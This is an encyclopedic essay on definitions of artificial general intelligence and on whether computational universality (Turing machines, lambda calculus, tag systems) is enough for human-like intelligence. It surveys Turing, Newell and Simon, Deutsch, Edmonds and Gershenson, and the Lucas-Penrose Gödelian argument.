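# Definitions of artificial general intelligence, and whether Turing-equivalence is enough for human-like intelligence

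## Universal computation and the term "artificial general intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system whose intelligence is not limited to particular tasks. Researchers disagree about the criterion. Some require success in every environment that a computer could simulate, while others require efficient learning, abilities that match people's, or the capacity to do paid work. Computational universality is an older and much more precise idea. In the 1930s, Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Emil Post each mathematically defined calculation by following rules, and Turing showed that a single machine, given suitable instructions, can carry out any such calculation. Discussions of AGI often turn to universal machines because both ideas concern a kind of generality.

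### Turing machines and the universal machine

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that works on a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a finite table lists the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. *Turing Machines*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with two states. In state 1 the machine writes 0, moves right and enters state 2. In state 2 it writes 1, moves right and returns to state 1. On a blank tape it writes 010101 and so on for ever.

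A Turing machine can add two numbers using four states. Suppose a row of n + 1 ones represents the number n, and a single 0 separates the two numbers, so 3 and 4 are written as 1111011111. The machine erases the leftmost 1, moves right to the 0, changes it to a 1, then returns to the left end and erases one more 1. This leaves eight ones, which represent 7. The machine's instruction table contains no reference to numbers, and the marks on the tape amount to addition only under a convention that people supply.

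Turing's definition idealises the machine by giving it an endless tape and no limit on the number of steps. A function therefore counts as computable however long it takes to compute, and even if it needs more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

Each machine so far does one job, but the same 1936 paper by Turing also describes a machine that can do the job of any other. Its tape holds a description of the other machine, written as a finite list of instructions, and the data that machine would have worked on. The universal machine finds the instruction that applies, carries it out and repeats. It needs only a memory for instructions and data and a mechanism that reads and carries out the instructions, so *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as a bare-bones model of almost every modern digital computer. A new task requires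 a new description on the tape but no new machinery. Without a description on its tape, the machine does nothing of interest. An unprogrammed universal machine, meaning one without a program that does anything intelligent, is still exactly as universal as a programmed one.

"Universal" here means universal among Turing machines, and there are well-defined problems that no Turing machine can solve. Turing proved that no machine can decide, for every Turing machine, whether that machine will ever print a 0. A counting argument shows that such limits are common. Every machine has a finite table of instructions, so all the machines can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, but Georg Cantor proved in 1874 that the real numbers cannot be numbered this way. There must therefore be real numbers whose digits no machine can generate.

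### Lambda calculus and tag systems

All computation in Church's formal system, the lambda calculus, consists of defining functions and applying them. The system has no tape or states. *The Lambda Calculus* (2012), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, introduces it with the expression λx[x² − 2x + 5], a function that takes a value of x. The system's central rule is to apply a function by substituting the given value for its variable, so applying this one to 2 gives 4 − 4 + 5, which is 5.

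The example borrows ordinary arithmetic to make it readable. The pure calculus contains only functions, so Church had to encode numbers as functions too, and these encodings now bear the name *Church numeral*. The numeral for 2 is

λf[λx[f(f x)]]

This function takes any function f and applies it twice. Given "add three" as f and 10 as the starting value x, it returns 16. The numeral for 5 applies f five times, and adding 2 to 5 means applying f five times and then twice more.

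Post's systems compute by rewriting strings of symbols. The simplest are tag systems, which Post devised in the 1920s but did not publish until 1943. A tag system has a rule for each symbol and a fixed number of symbols to delete. Each step finds the rule for the string's first symbol, adds the symbols given by that rule to the right-hand end, and then deletes the fixed number of symbols from the left. An example adapted from the logician Liesbeth De Mol has the rules a → bc, b → a and c → aaa, and deletes two symbols at a time. Starting from aaa, it runs as follows.

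| Step | String | First symbol | Added on the right | String after deleting two symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | aaa | a | bc | abc |
| 2 | abc | a | bc | cbc |
| 3 | cbc | c | aaa | caaa |
| 4 | caaa | c | aaa | aaaaa |

If a string of n copies of a stands for the number n, the system has turned 3 into 5. In general, it turns an odd number n into (3n + 1)/2 and an even number n into n/2. From 5 it goes to 8, 4, 2 and 1, then stops because a single a is too short to delete two symbols from.

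Post had hoped to find methods for predicting what tag systems would do. Neary and Woods (2011) recount in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that he found very simple ones behaved in extremely complicated ways. Some forty years later, Marvin Minsky explained this behavior by proving that tag systems can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. John Cocke and Minsky then showed that deleting two symbols at a time is enough to do this.

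### Equivalence and the Church–Turing thesis

Turing machines, the lambda calculus and Post's string-rewriting systems look very different, but they compute exactly the same functions. Turing proved this for the lambda calculus and Turing machines while preparing his 1936 paper for publication, and later proofs added Post's systems. Such proofs show that each system can simulate the other. For example, one procedure converts any Turing machine and its tape into the rules and starting string of a tag system, so that the strings that follow encode the successive states of the tape. Another procedure converts tag systems into Turing machines. A system is Turing-equivalent if, given unlimited time and memory, it can compute exactly the functions that Turing machines can.

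Turing-equivalent systems can compute the same functions, but they may compute them in different ways. For example, the lambda calculus terms λx[x + 1] and λx[(x + 2) − 1] always give the same value for the same input, but they express different rules.

The Church–Turing thesis connects these formal systems with an informal notion. It holds that whatever can be computed by an "effective method", a Turing machine can compute. The phrase is a technical one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement, a method is effective if it meets four conditions:

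- it consists of a finite number of exact instructions;
- it produces the result in a finite number of steps, provided nobody makes an error;
- a human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only pencil and paper;
- it requires no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

Long multiplication is such a method. The thesis was originally about the person in the third condition, since in 1936 a "computer" was somebody who calculated for a living. It is about what such a clerk can do by rote, although later writers have often stretched it to cover minds or physical processes in general.

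The converse is easy to establish, because a Turing machine's table is a list of exact instructions that a patient clerk could follow. The thesis itself is harder to prove, because one of the two ideas it relates is informal. Church initially proposed it as a definition, and Post objected that calling it a definition would hide the fact that it was a working hypothesis in need of continual checking.

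One argument for the hypothesis is that every attempt to make the informal idea exact has produced the same class of functions. The logician Georg Kreisel objected that the agreement of many definitions does not exclude a systematic error common to all of them. There is a precedent for caution in the primitive recursive functions, which for a few years in the 1920s looked like a candidate for everything calculable, until Wilhelm Ackermann described a function outside the class that people could calculate by rote.

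Turing's argument is stronger because it starts from how a human clerk calculates. The clerk can distinguish only finitely many symbols, can see only a limited number of squares of paper at a glance, and needs only finitely many states of mind to keep track of the work. Turing showed that a machine can reproduce any calculation done within those limits. Kurt Gödel, who had thought Church's proposal thoroughly unsatisfactory, accepted the thesis only after seeing Turing's analysis.

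### Complete formalisms and universal machines

Abram Demski's *Turing-Complete vs Turing-Universal* distinguishes two terms that people often use interchangeably. A machine is universal if, for every Turing machine, there is a string of bits that, once fed in, makes it give the same output as that Turing machine for every input. A formalism is Turing-complete if it can be used to simulate any computable function, and its inputs and outputs need not be bits as long as they can be converted. The lambda calculus is the standard example. A Turing-complete system can compute at least the Turing-computable functions, whereas a Turing-equivalent system can compute exactly those functions.

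Demski concedes that this usage is not standard. Demski concludes from it that a learning method whose starting assumptions rest on a universal machine has a better guarantee than one built on the lambda calculus, but this is disputed. One reader sketched a lambda-based version that seemed just as good, and another argued that a probabilistic lambda calculus removes the difference.

The point about translation does not depend on that dispute. The usual definition of Turing-completeness does not specify how much work the translator may do, and Demski knows of no agreed rule for this. Without one, somebody could claim that the digits of a constant such as π are Turing-complete because one can search them for the answer to any problem and read it off. That claim would be absurd, because the person searching does all the computing. The same doubt can arise whenever somebody calls an unlikely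 object a computer.

### How little universality takes

In 1956 Claude Shannon asked how small a universal Turing machine could be, measured by its number of states and symbols. Minsky and Shigeru Watanabe competed to find the smallest in the early 1960s, and in 1962 Minsky found one with seven states and four symbols. It simulated tag systems, which have been central to the subject ever since. *On Small Universal Reversible Turing Machines* (Yokoyama, 2026) lists the small machines that later researchers found: 2 states with 18 symbols, 3 with 9, 4 with 6, 5 with 5, 6 with 4, 9 with 3, and 15 with 2. The instruction table for the machine with four states and six symbols has only 24 entries.

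Very small Turing machines cannot be universal. No machine with a single state is universal, and neither is any with two symbols and only two or three states, at least if one table entry must be reserved for halting. Extra restrictions raise the minimum size only a little. Yokoyama studied reversible machines, in which every configuration has at most one predecessor, so the computation never loses information about its past. Universal reversible machines exist with 3 states and 600 symbols, with 10 states and 7 symbols, and with 85 states and 2 symbols, but two states are never enough, however many symbols the machine has. Yokoyama proved all of this in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

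Systems that nobody designed as computers can be universal too. Rule 110 is a row of cells, each of which is 0 or 1. At each tick, a cell becomes 0 if it and both its neighbours were 1, or if it and its right-hand neighbour were both 0. Otherwise it becomes 1. Matthew Cook proved Rule 110 universal by showing that it can imitate a variant of Post's tag systems, which can imitate ordinary tag systems, which can in turn imitate any Turing machine. Neary and Woods also describe Langton's ant, which moves over a grid of two-coloured squares, turning according to the colour of each square and flipping that colour as it leaves. Another machine in their survey never writes anything and stores its data in the position of its head on a patterned plane. Conway's Game of Life, which has no players and consists of cells on a grid that live or die by simple rules, is also Turing-complete, and Demski says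 the term can apply to video games as well.

Several of these results require an infinite background prepared in advance. Cook's proof needs a particular pattern repeated endlessly on both sides of the input, and Langton's ant and the machine that never writes also need infinite backgrounds. Neary and Woods call such systems "weakly universal". The background can do some of the work that a standard machine must do itself, so the smallest weakly universal machines are even smaller, with tables of only 8, 9 or 12 entries. Even without such a background, a universal machine needs very little machinery, and what it does depends almost entirely on the program someone gives it.

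### The term "artificial general intelligence"

The earliest known use of the term comes from outside AI research. Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland, used it in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about new weapons and the stability of peace written for a 1997 conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud set three conditions for advanced artificial general intelligence. The system must match or exceed the human brain in speed and complexity, be able to learn general knowledge and reason with it, and be usable in practically any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples included running a mine, flying an aircraft and planning a battle. The systems did not have to be conscious or modelled on the brain.

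Gubrud's paper did not spread the term. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about powerful AI with broad abilities, provisionally titled "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that this title was too controversial, so he asked friends for a better one. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM gives 2007. Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years after adopting the term.

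The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor Ray Kurzweil was using. Goertzel and Pennachin disliked it because it implied that existing systems were weak, when some, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, were not. The philosopher John Searle had also already given "strong AI" a different meaning, to do with whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "Artificial general intelligence" caught on among computer scientists who, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, were frustrated by what they saw as a narrowing of their field. Goertzel, who helped make the term popular, was never wholly happy with it, particularly the word "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. From the start, then, he took generality to be a matter of degree, whereas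 a Turing machine is either universal or not.

### Human-level and human-like

Gubrud's definition requires human-level intelligence, meaning that the system performs as well as people do. This differs from human-like intelligence, which means that the system works or behaves the way people do. Allen Newell and colleagues saw this difference in 1958 when writing about chess. *What is AGI?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes their suggestion that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. They also cautioned that there might be some trick that was to human thought as the wheel is to the leg, excellent at the task but no help in understanding people. Computers overtook the best human players in the late 1990s, largely by searching far more positions than any person could.

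Tests for AGI also differ on whether a machine must resemble a person. In the Turing test, a program must pass for a person in conversation. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson instead proposed testing whether machines could do the jobs that people do, which a machine could pass without resembling a person. Similarly, the two λ-terms for adding one give the same results by different rules. Turing-equivalence concerns only results, so it cannot by itself show that a system thinks in a human way.

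### Three questions about universality and intelligence

Arguments about whether Turing-equivalence is enough for intelligence often run together three questions that can have different answers.

A universal machine could, in principle, be programmed to be intelligent if a suitable program exists. If a Turing machine can compute everything that goes into intelligent behaviour, such a program exists, whether or not anyone ever finds it or builds a computer fast enough to run it.

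If universality is sufficient for intelligence, then a system is intelligent simply because it is universal, even before anyone has programmed it. Rule 110 and the machine with 24 table entries would therefore be intelligent. Someone can believe that a universal system could be programmed to be intelligent without accepting this conclusion, just as a blank notebook could contain a great novel without already being one.

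Strictly speaking, no physical computer is universal, because none has unlimited memory, and neither is a brain considered on its own. People who call a laptop universal mean that it would be if its memory could grow without limit. Whether an intelligent system must be universal even in this looser sense depends on what it is required to do. A system that is not universal might be able to do a fixed list of jobs, but success in every computable environment is a far more demanding standard.

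## The view that a universal computer needs only the right program

Many people who think that artificial general intelligence is possible believe that a universal computer with enough speed and memory needs only the right program to be intelligent. Turing (1950) gave the classic statement of this view in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. Later versions rest on a theory of symbols or on the laws of physics. All versions imply that some program would make a universal machine intelligent, without implying that universality alone is enough.

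### Turing's argument from imitation

Turing begins with discrete-state machines, which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that turns by a third of a turn every second unless a lever stops it, and that lights a lamp in one of its three positions. One table gives the next position for each present position and lever setting, and another gives the state of the lamp. Anyone who has the tables can predict everything the wheel will do. A digital computer is the same sort of machine with vastly more states. Turing estimated that the computer then running at Manchester had about 2 to the power 165,000.

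Like the universal machine of 1936, a digital computer can work from another machine's tables and print the same output. With enough storage and speed, it can therefore mimic any discrete-state machine. Turing used this to simplify the question of whether a machine could do well in his imitation game, now known as the Turing test. If some discrete-state machine could do well, so could any particular digital computer, given enough storage and speed and the right program.

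Turing used the same reasoning to answer Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine had no pretensions to originate anything. Babbage never completed this mechanical computer, but its design was universal. Turing replied that if some discrete-state machine can think for itself, the Engine could have mimicked that machine, given a suitable program and enough storage and speed.

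Turing accepted that brains are not discrete-state machines. A small error in measuring the impulse that reaches a neuron may make a large difference to the impulse that leaves it, so a computer might be unable to predict exactly what a brain will do. He answered that imitation does not require exact prediction. A differential analyser, which calculates with continuously varying quantities, might give slightly different answers when asked for π. A digital computer cannot predict these answers, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with a 55 per cent chance of choosing 3.14 and smaller chances of choosing the others. An interrogator would find it very difficult to tell the two machines apart. This is a good reply about conversation, but it leaves open whether the computer works anything like a brain.

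The argument also assumes that one could in principle predict a brain's behaviour by calculation, a premise Turing discussed in a BBC radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?* (1951). The astronomer Arthur Eddington had argued that quantum indeterminacy rules out such predictions. Turing said that listeners could reasonably challenge this assumption, along with those about speed and storage. He thought that imitating a brain would probably take a machine at least a hundred times as large as the Manchester computer, but not a more complicated one, because all the complexity would be in the program.

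In the same talk, Turing compared the would-be programmer to someone on a desert island who wants to write a treatise on family life on Mars. The writer has too little paper and would not know what to put on it anyway. Turing added that knowing how to write and that books can hold most knowledge still has some value. He therefore agreed with critics who refused to call computers "electronic brains" because nobody knew how to program them to behave like brains.

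### The child machine

Turing guessed that a program for the imitation game would need no more than about a billion binary digits of storage, half the content of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* by his figures. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish the job if they never threw anything away, so he wanted a quicker method.

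An adult's mind is the product of its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Turing therefore proposed programming a child's mind and then teaching it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", because a small mechanism would be easy to program. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, change the design and try again. This procedure resembles evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural selection. It should be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change to fix it instead of waiting for a chance mutation.

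The teacher would use rewards, which make the machine more likely to repeat what it has just done, and punishments, which make it less likely to. These could only be part of the teaching, because the pupil learns very little from each one. A child who had to discover the text of a poem by guessing, and received a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before finishing. The teacher would therefore also need a language for giving instructions, and could use rewards and punishments to train the machine to obey them. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his methods too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

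Turing argued that a machine with fixed rules can learn, though this may seem paradoxical, because learning changes only less important, more temporary rules. He suggested a parallel with the United States Constitution. A universal machine stores the temporary rules as data, so learning requires a suitable program but no new kind of machine.

Turing had explored a different approach in a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*. Numerico, in *The New Machine*, describes the report's "unorganised machines", which would be built largely at random from standard parts. One kind starts with an incomplete table of instructions. When it reaches a gap, it picks an action at random, and a pleasure signal then makes the choice permanent while a pain signal cancels it. Such a machine is not universal when built and can become so only through training. Numerico concludes that Turing expected true intelligence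 only from a machine organised like a brain, and thought of imitation by an ordinary computer as a kind of cheating. This is hard to reconcile with the 1950 paper, which requires only an ordinary digital computer with enough storage, enough speed and a program. An ordinary computer can also simulate an unorganised machine and its training, so the choice between them affects how people might find the program but has little bearing on whether one exists.

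### Physical symbol systems

Turing's argument places no restriction on what the program would be like. Two founders of AI research, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were more specific. Newell and Simon (1976), in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, define a physical symbol system as a machine containing physical patterns, called symbols, which combine into larger structures called expressions. The machine also has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. Two further notions are central to the definition:

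- An expression *designates* an object if the system can use the expression to affect the object, or to behave in ways that depend on it.
- The system *interprets* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry that process out.

The programming language Lisp, considered as a machine, comes very close to this definition. Lisp grew out of the list-processing programs of the 1950s, in which an entry in a list could be the address of another list. Newell and Simon recall that colleagues asked which list finally held the data, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating other symbols. The zeros and ones on a Turing machine's tape, by contrast, do not appear to designate anything.

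Newell and Simon's hypothesis is that "a physical symbol system has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". By "sufficient" they mean that any large enough system of this kind "can be organized further to exhibit general intelligence", not that every such system is already intelligent, as people sometimes assume. A payroll program written in Lisp, which runs on a physical symbol system but is not intelligent, is therefore not a counterexample. To refute this half of the hypothesis, a critic would have to show that no reorganisation could make such a system intelligent, however large it was. By "necessary" they mean that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will prove on analysis to be a physical symbol system.

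Newell and Simon describe a physical symbol system as an instance of a universal machine. Newell returned to the connection in *Physical Symbol Systems* (1980), written for the first conference of the Cognitive Science Society. According to UCSD's *Reading guide* to that paper, he defined a simple symbol system and showed that it was computationally equivalent to a universal machine.

This equivalence makes the sufficiency half of the hypothesis seem modest. If some program would make a universal machine intelligent, any large enough symbol system can run it, as Turing had already argued. The necessity half is much stronger, because it implies that every generally intelligent system works by manipulating symbols and is universal, at least if we ignore its memory limits. Someone could believe that a computer can simulate any brain and still reject both implications.

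Newell and Simon considered their hypothesis an empirical generalisation and knew of no way to prove it logically. Their evidence for sufficiency was twenty years of AI programs. Early chess programs did well just to play legally and with some sign of purpose, but within ten or fifteen years chess programs were competing with serious amateurs. Their evidence for necessity came from psychology. Researchers recorded people thinking aloud as they solved problems, and used the transcripts to write programs such as the General Problem Solver. Newell and Simon also thought the lack of any rival theory specific enough to compete supported their hypothesis.

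At the time, this was weak evidence for so broad a claim, because a collection of programs that each handle one kind of task does not show that a single program could have the full range of human abilities. Since then, neural networks, which learn numerical connection strengths from examples, have emerged as a rival approach. Researchers dispute whether a trained network contains symbols in Newell and Simon's sense. If it does not, its successes count against the claim that a physical symbol system is necessary for intelligence. They also support the claim that such a system is sufficient, because neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, which are physical symbol systems.

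The claim that symbol systems are necessary for intelligence is also difficult to test. In *'Physical Symbol Systems' and Human Cognition*, a 1999 note for students, Port complained that Newell was committed in advance to an "almost spiritual" notion of information processing. That criticism is harsh, since Newell and Simon said their hypothesis could be false. But they also remarked that rival psychological theories were vague enough to reinterpret as theories of information processing. If rival theories can be reinterpreted so easily, the hypothesis is hard to refute.

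Newell and Simon were clearer than Turing about why the right program is hard to find. A chess program can easily generate legal moves and recognise checkmate, but no known program or person can generate only winning moves. Since real machines have limited time, they must search selectively, using rough and often mistaken estimates of which possibilities are promising. Newell and Simon concluded that intelligence is largely the ability to search well, and they held that it comes in degrees.

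### Deutsch's argument from physics

In his radio talk, Turing had to assume that calculation could in principle predict what a brain does. The physicist David Deutsch, who founded quantum computation, believes this assumption follows from physics. In a 1985 paper he argued that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system. An ordinary universal computer can simulate a quantum computer, though perhaps far more slowly. Since a brain is a finite physical system, there must be a program that makes a universal computer do what a brain does. AGI is therefore possible unless brains depend on physical processes that no computer can simulate.

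In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch also concludes that if all thinking is computation, and any universal computer can emulate any other, then human brains can think anything an AGI can. They might need more time or memory, but technology could make up the difference.

Deutsch thinks the missing program is one that creates explanations. He gives the example of an early human watching someone cut a groove in a piece of wood and gather dry kindling to put in it. To learn from this, the observer must guess what the groove and the kindling are for. Most first guesses will be wrong, so the observer must also criticise them and think of better ones. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch holds that all new knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism. He considers Bayesian updating inadequate because it only adjusts the probabilities of existing hypotheses and cannot supply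 a new one.

On this view, nobody can specify in advance what the program's output should be. Programmers have improved chess engines by progressively narrowing their search to lines of play likely to win. An AGI could also learn to win at chess, but it could instead refuse to play, aim for an amusing position or invent a new game. Deutsch concludes that creating an AGI would be more like raising a child than writing other programs. This resembles Turing's proposal, except that Deutsch thinks a stream of external rewards and punishments would be poison to creative thought.

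Deutsch also predicted that developers would have to stop training programs to meet testable objectives. They have not, and the most capable general-purpose systems built since 2019 were trained this way. His prediction can be correct only if those systems do not really think. The argument from physics concerns only whether a suitable program exists, so it does not depend on this prediction.

### Universal explainers

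Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) describes human beings as "universal explainers". A universal explainer could, with enough time and memory, understand anything that any other explainer could, however little it knows now.

Deutsch holds that this ability is all or nothing. He compares it with systems that became universal in a single step. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers get larger, but ten digits are enough to write every whole number if a digit's place determines its value. Similarly, adding a few operations can turn a calculating machine into a universal computer. Deutsch expects explanation to work the same way, so that no subject is permanently closed to a mind that can conjecture and criticise freely. He also argues that a permanent boundary to human understanding would undermine the explanations within it, because whatever lay beyond the boundary could affect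 everything inside. People would then be no better off than if they believed in the supernatural.

It still seems possible for an explainer to be limited. Roman numerals are not universal, but merchants kept accounts with them for centuries. Likewise, a program might invent and criticise explanations of chemical reactions but have no way to represent another person's beliefs. Deutsch could deny that this program really explains anything, but then his claim that explaining is all or nothing would be true only by definition. A limit to somebody's understanding also doesn't make the world beyond it supernatural. For example, the tides have an ordinary explanation even though dogs cannot understand them.

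Prehistory is also a difficulty for this view. Deutsch holds that human ancestors could create explanations during hundreds of thousands of years in which almost nothing improved. He attributes the stagnation to cultures that trained children to conform so thoroughly that as adults they could not wish for progress. His main evidence that they had the ability is that children could not otherwise have learned language or other complex behaviour. But if the ability to explain came in degrees and grew slowly, the long stagnation would not require such extreme suppression to explain it.

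The comparison with computers does little to settle whether one explainer can reach all the explanations that another can. Turing's proof that universal machines exist rests on an exact definition of a machine, but nobody has an equally exact definition of an explanation, or a similar proof for explainers. Knowing that the brain is a universal computer is not enough either, since a chess engine runs on a universal computer and still plays only chess. A person with enough paper and time could carry out an AGI's program by hand, but might not understand any of the thoughts it produced.

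### Universality without learning or culture

Even if any universal computer could be intelligent, Turing argued in his 1948 report that universality alone does not make a machine intelligent. He described turning a brain or a machine into a universal machine as the most extreme form of discipline, and said that intelligence also required initiative. Numerico treats the tension between discipline and initiative as central to Turing's thinking about machines. In 1950, Turing described intelligent behaviour as a departure from the complete discipline of ordinary computation, but one slight enough not to become random.

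An unprogrammed universal machine would fail the Turing test because it would have nothing to say, and an untrained language model would do no better. In *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) make the stronger claim that an "out-of-the-box" Turing machine, one that contains only what its designers deliberately put there, would also fail.

Edmonds and Gershenson have a long test in mind. A prepared script might fool a judge for a few minutes, but in a longer conversation the judge can return to earlier topics and check whether the answers are consistent. The machine must also adapt to the judge's style and concerns. Edmonds and Gershenson appeal to the social intelligence hypothesis, which holds that human brains evolved mainly to let people coordinate and build up shared knowledge, so that groups could live in places as different as the tundra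 and the Kalahari. The ability to solve puzzles would then be a by-product of social ability. If this is broadly right, people can converse as they do only because they absorbed an enormous amount of knowledge while growing up in a culture, and a machine would need a long period of socialisation too. Their case does not depend entirely on this hypothesis, because ordinary conversation relies on a shared culture however brains evolved.

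Edmonds and Gershenson add a mathematical argument that learning is different from computation. It uses Turing's halting problem, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No Turing machine can solve it in general. Edmonds and Gershenson consider only the first *n* programs and the first *n* inputs. The answers fit in a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, where an entry is 1 if the program stops on that input and 0 if it does not. Since the table is finite, for any particular *n* there is a machine with the correct table built in, but no single machine can produce the correct table for every *n*. If one could, it could be used to solve the halting problem for any program and input, by choosing an *n* large enough to include them and looking up the entry.

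A learner can still arrive at the correct table. It starts with a zero in every entry, runs all the programs for longer and longer, and changes a program's entry to 1 when that program stops. Any program that stops does so after a finite time, so the table eventually becomes correct and stays correct, although nobody can tell when it has. Edmonds and Gershenson conclude that some things are learnable but not computable.

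However, the learner is itself a short program, which a universal machine can run. Unlike an ordinary computation, it never stops with a final answer but keeps revising a provisional one. Edmonds and Gershenson expect formalists to object to this comparison, and reply that the difference between halting and continuing is the central point. They make a good case that a single computation with a fixed end is a poor model of a mind, but they have not shown that a universal machine cannot learn, and they accept that a physical computer can both learn and compute.

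They also concede that, once a machine has absorbed a culture, an engineer could "compile" the result into a Turing machine. They object that the compiled machine would have stopped learning, like a patient who keeps old memories but cannot form new ones. Such a patient seems normal at first, but the problem becomes obvious as the conversation goes on. A machine that receives the whole conversation so far as input at every turn need not have this problem, because its program could refer to anything the judge had said earlier. The engineer could also include the learning procedure in the program, along with what the machine had already learned.

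Edmonds and Gershenson also deny that general intelligence exists. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, under which all learning methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But Turing's argument requires only a machine that can do what people do, not one that does well on every possible problem. Turing agreed that the machine would need an education.

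## The view that minds are not captured by Turing computation

Critics of the idea that a universal computer needs only the right program have made three different claims. Some hold that minds can do things no Turing machine can, so the right program does not exist. Others accept that a program could produce all the right behaviour, but deny that running it would be enough for understanding. A third group accepts that people compute nothing that a Turing machine cannot, but points out that two systems can compute the same functions in very different ways. Only the first claim, if true, would rule out a computer that matches people at everything.

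### The argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known argument that minds outdo machines starts from a theorem Kurt Gödel published in 1931 about formal systems, which consist of axioms and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. A formal system is consistent if its rules never allow both a statement and its negation to be derived. Gödel showed that for every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic, some true statements of arithmetic cannot be proved within it.

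The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, applied this theorem to minds. His argument runs as follows.

1. A machine has a definite number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. Someone with enough time and paper could write the assumptions down as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system, S.
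2. Gödel's method yields a sentence, G, which amounts to "this sentence cannot be proved in S".
3. Suppose S could prove G. Checking a proof is a routine calculation, so S could also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G. S would then be inconsistent.
4. If S is consistent, therefore, it cannot prove G. Since this is just what G states, G is true.
5. The machine cannot produce G as true, but a person who follows the argument can see that it is true.
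6. The person is therefore not that machine. The same steps apply to any other machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the mind.

An engineer might respond by adding G to the machine's axioms, but this makes a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. The engineer could build in a rule for adding every such sentence as it arises, but the rule is finite and definite, so Gödel's method also applies to the enlarged system. Lucas compares the dispute to a game in which his opponent first specifies a particular machine and Lucas then finds something it cannot do.

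Turing remarked in 1950 that this would be only a "petty triumph" over one machine, and that nobody could triumph over all machines at once. Lucas replies that he is asking only whether minds and machines are the same, not which is better, and that one trivial difference is enough to show they are not the same. He accepts that a machine could imitate any particular piece of mental behaviour and outdo people in nearly every respect. So even if his argument succeeded, a computer might still reach human level at almost everything people care about.

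The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in books published in 1989 and 1994. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem*, he inferred that consciousness must arise from quantum processes and that explaining it might take a revolution in physics. Deutsch's quantum computers would not be enough, because ordinary computers can simulate them. Penrose needs a physical process that no computer can simulate, and Deutsch's argument from physics implies that no such process exists.

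### Whether people can establish their own consistency

Steps 3 and 4 prove only a conditional statement: if S is consistent, then G is true. The machine can prove this too, because the reasoning is simple enough to carry out within S. To assert G outright, a person must also know that S is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If a person's mathematical reasoning is equivalent to S, that person cannot prove S consistent either, and has no advantage over the machine.

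The philosopher Hilary Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system can prove every sentence, including G. Lucas answered that people contradict themselves by mistake and withdraw the contradiction when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would accept any statement at all. He also argued that Gödel's second theorem rules out only a formal proof of a system's consistency from inside that system, so people can still argue for it informally from outside. He added that people must assume their own consistency to think at all.

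None of this shows that people are consistent. A necessary assumption can still be false, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that although people can step outside a particular system of arithmetic, it is unclear how they could step outside themselves. Contradictions can also go unnoticed. The informal set theory that mathematicians used in the late nineteenth century was inconsistent, yet they did not assert everything before the inconsistency was discovered. Lucas mentions this case and replies that people get rid of a contradiction once they find it, but being willing to correct mistakes does not guarantee that none remain.

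A machine could correct its mistakes too. The logician Hartley Rogers proposed one that would adopt unproved statements as provisional axioms and drop any that led to a contradiction. Lucas objected that such a machine still follows definite rules, so Gödel's method applies to it. But like the learner that Edmonds and Gershenson describe, Rogers's machine never signals that its list is final, and the statements it eventually settles on need not be the theorems of any formal system, so Gödel's method may not apply.

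Paul Benacerraf raised a separate difficulty in 1967. Constructing G requires a thorough understanding of S, and a formal system equivalent to a human mind might be too complicated for any human to understand. Lucas replied that other mathematicians and computers could help, but could not guarantee they would succeed. C. H. Whiteley had already observed that people have blind spots much like the machine's. Lucas cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula", although everyone else can see it is true.

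Gödel defended a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture. As the logician Roman Kossak states it, either no algorithm can capture the human mathematical mind, or there are absolutely undecidable problems, which no human reasoning could ever settle. Someone who thinks minds are machines can accept that such problems exist.

### The argument from complex systems

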